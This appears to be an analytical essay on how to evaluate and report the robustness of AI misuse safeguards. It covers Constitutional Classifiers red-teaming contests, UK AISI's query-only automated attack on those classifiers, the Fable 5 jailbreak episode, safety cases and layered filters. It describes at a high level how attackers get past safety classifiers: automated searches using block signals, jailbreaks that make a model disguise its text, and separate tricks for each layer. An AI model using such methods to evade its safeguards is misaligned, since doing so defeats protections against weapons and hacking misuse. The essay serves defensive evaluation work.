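*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the system, describes a public challenge in February 2025 to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four people then did so over the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic could have reported another test in which nobody fully broke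 the defence.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

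*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs in later contests with eight questions. The first is the earlier design, which checks requests and replies separately. The second, the exchange classifier, judges each reply together with the request that led to it. The last two save computation by using a lightweight filter to decide which conversations a more computationally demanding one should check. In the table, a vulnerability is high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and universal if it did so for all eight.

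| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate rests on a single vulnerability, which is too few to establish that it is the most robust. If the production version were exactly as weak as the design with separate filters, and every query had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 queries would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time. The contests also differed in their rules,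 questions and protected models.

A larger test of the same kind had already missed universal jailbreaks that existed, which is a better reason to doubt that finding none means much. Contestants found none for the two-stage design either, after nearly three times as many queries. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

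In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that needs to know only whether the filter has blocked each input. One run cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the whole contest for the production version. Without the attack, the protected model's answers to harmful questions that the attack had not practised on contained none of the technical details on a scoring list. With it, they contained an average of 25.5%, or 68% with some basic improvements to the prompts. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have counted as universal in its contest. A similar run against the filter on requests to OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210.

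The $330 excludes most of the effort. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with help. The attackers also used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The institute doesn't identify the version of the classifiers it attacked, so its result can't be compared with a particular row of the table.

### Fable 5

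Anthropic made a narrower claim when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Red-teamers from the company, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking without finding a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic expected that someone eventually would find one, and said that narrower jailbreaks were already possible.

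On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no details, but the company believed the reason was a jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the models returned the next day.

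If that account is accurate, the jailbreak didn't refute anything Anthropic had claimed, though it would have refuted a claim that nobody could get past the safeguards at all. The company and the government may therefore have agreed about what happened but disagreed about how much it mattered. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in making the jailbreak seem minor.

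Anthropic later proposed a scale for the severity of such jailbreaks. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A jailbreak that gives no new capability has zero severity, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a model tricked into finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. This would have been a severe jailbreak in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale is a company's draft, but it separates two questions that people often confuse: whether someone has broken a defence and how much harm the break could do.

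### Rewriting "blocks 99% of attacks"

Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks 99% of attacks on a chatbot. A customer can't learn from this figure how hard the attackers tried, whether one person could use the same successful method on every request, or how many harmless conversations the filter blocks.

With invented results, a claim that outsiders could check might read like this:

> The filter is meant to stop users of our chatbot from getting detailed help with chemical weapons. We assume they know how it works but can't read its parameters, and that they see only the chatbot's replies. An attack counts as successful if one method gets useful answers to at least half of 50 requests that the attacker hasn't practised on, according to chemists who check every answer. We hired 12 outside specialists for 40 hours each. None succeeded in the first 10 hours, two had succeeded after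 20, and five after 40. Without the filter, all 12 succeeded within two hours. We also made ten runs of the strongest automated attack we could build, with 100,000 queries each, and three succeeded. When we planted 20 weaknesses in copies of the filter, the specialists and the automated attack together found 17. The filter wrongly blocks 0.3% of ordinary conversations and 4% of students' chemistry questions. These results apply to the version we released on 1 March. Approved researchers can test that version and read every failed and successful attempt. We make no claim about attackers who obtain the model's parameters.

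The claim's first paragraph gives the threat model and defines success, and its last sentence identifies the attackers the defence is not meant to stop. UK AISI, for instance, notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets.

The second paragraph is more useful than the 99% figure because it reports failures. Readers can see how success rises with effort and how much of the difficulty comes from the filter. They can also judge how much a clean result means, because the same attackers found most of the planted weaknesses. But 12 specialists is a small sample. Although none succeeded in the first ten hours, the reasoning behind the rule of three implies that up to about 22% of similar specialists might.

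The company could summarise these results in a claim such as "most specialists will need more than 20 hours to defeat this filter". Outsiders can refute that claim by hiring their own specialists.

A claim needs to include how much the defence hinders ordinary users, because a defence can always look better by blocking more. Anthropic's first prototype is an extreme case of this. The company has also said that the filters on Fable 5 deliberately block many harmless security requests, to be surer of catching harmful ones. Even a precise figure needs a fair comparison. In its summary of the later classifiers, Anthropic reports that the production version refuses 87% less harmless traffic than the original, based on rates of 0.05% and 0.38%. But in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the design with separate filters refused only 0.073%, and two of the three newer designs refused less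 than the production version does.

Outside access matters because a developer can choose which tests to run and which to report. Image researchers can publish their whole defence, but a company may have good reasons not to publish a filter against weapons questions. It can still give the filter to testers it trusts. Anthropic let the US government's CAISI and the UK's AISI attack several versions of its classifiers before release. This is less open than a cipher competition, because the company decides who takes part, but outside testers can find problems that the developer's own statement would leave out.

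### Guidance and safety cases

UK AISI's official 2025 guidance on safeguards against misuse asks developers for much the same information: what their safeguards must achieve, a description of them, evidence that they work, a plan for reassessing them after release, and an explanation of why all this is sufficient. The invented claim above covers the first three fairly well, but it doesn't include a plan for reassessment, so nobody would know what to do when a new attack appears in April.

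It also doesn't show whether 20 hours of specialist work is enough to keep people safe. A safety case addresses such questions with a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for an imaginary developer. The developer hires red-teamers to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up and how much harm this would prevent. It repeats the estimate as new jailbreaks appear.

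Such an argument depends on an accurate estimate of effort. If the red-teamers missed an easy attack, the answer may be wrong even if the rest of the calculation is right. The model of harm can also contain a strong hidden assumption. In a simple example from Sharma and colleagues, making a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps were independent and the attacker needed all ten answers, the chance of success would be only 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak that works on one step will probably work on the others, so the true chance could be far higher. Sharma and colleagues describe their model as an illustration, not a precise estimate.

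### Attackers who don't use the strongest methods

Most real attackers don't have months to develop an algorithm. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at fraudulent websites that had caused trouble for a security company's machine-learning detector. The attackers had relied on simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping company logos. On this view, researchers who reject every defence that an expert can break are applying a standard that has little to do with how defences are used.

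Imperfect defences can be worth deploying. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but they still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence because they are easy to add and stop some opportunistic attacks. A filter that blocks 95% of casual users who copy an old jailbreak prevents misuse, even if an expert can get past it.

A defence can also reduce what a successful attacker gains. Some jailbreaks get past a filter by making the model split up or disguise its text, and the extra work makes its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two such jailbreaks it answered only 32.3% and 49% correctly. An attacker who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have trouble using the result. The difference between the two jailbreaks also suggests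 that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

None of this supports a claim of robustness. The evidence about real attackers describes what they do against today's defences, and they use simple tricks partly because those work. If a new filter stops those tricks, some attackers will look for better ones, and one expert can publish or sell a method to the rest. UK AISI withheld its code and some details of its algorithm for this reason. How much a rare expert matters also depends on the harm. A shop may accept that one fraud in a thousand succeeds, but a single successful attack with a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

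The threat model should describe a realistic attacker. For example, a company may claim that its filter stops people who copy published jailbreaks and spend less than an hour on them. Testers can check this by giving ordinary users a current collection of jailbreaks and a one-hour time limit. The company can't use that test to claim that the filter also stops experts.

### When layers help

Developers often put several imperfect defences in a row. Suppose one filter misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%. The chance that an attack gets past both is

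$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks (10% × 10%) get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, and the second filter adds overhead without stopping any more attacks.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from their first contest. With only Claude's own training to refuse, the attacks had a success rate of about 14%. Adding the filter on requests reduced this to 2%, and adding the filter on replies reduced it to 0.5%. Every layer helped, but the prompts were fixed, so the figures don't show how well an attacker would do after adjusting to the complete system.

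Cunningham and colleagues examined why some combinations of filters work better than others. One filter, called a probe, uses the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes. The others are separate language models that read the text. On about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a text filter agreed less about which were suspicious than two text filters did. Combining the probe with a text filter also blocked more attacks than combining the two text filters. The researchers chose each filter's weight using the same conversations on which they measured the result, which may have made the result look slightly better than it should. However, equal weights did almost as well.

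Even if two filters make unrelated mistakes on old attacks, an attacker can search for a new attack that defeats both. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. An attacker may also be able to use a separate trick for each layer. UK AISI's attack dealt only with the classifier, so its researchers added a simple human-written jailbreak to stop the model itself from refusing. The jailbreak was much easier to find than the attack on the classifier, so the two layers together were hardly more difficult to defeat than the classifier alone.

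A layer can also fail for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In the first contest, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error. The error allowed the system to send the user up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful text. A second filter connected to the same faulty program would not have helped.

An extra layer is most useful if it uses information that the attacker can't easily control, or limits something other than the text, such as an agent's actions. UK AISI recommends monitoring many requests together, because its attack sent hundreds of thousands of queries and the filter blocked many of them. A filter that checks one request at a time can't detect this pattern, but a monitor could close the account long before the attack finished, unless the attacker had spread the queries over many accounts.
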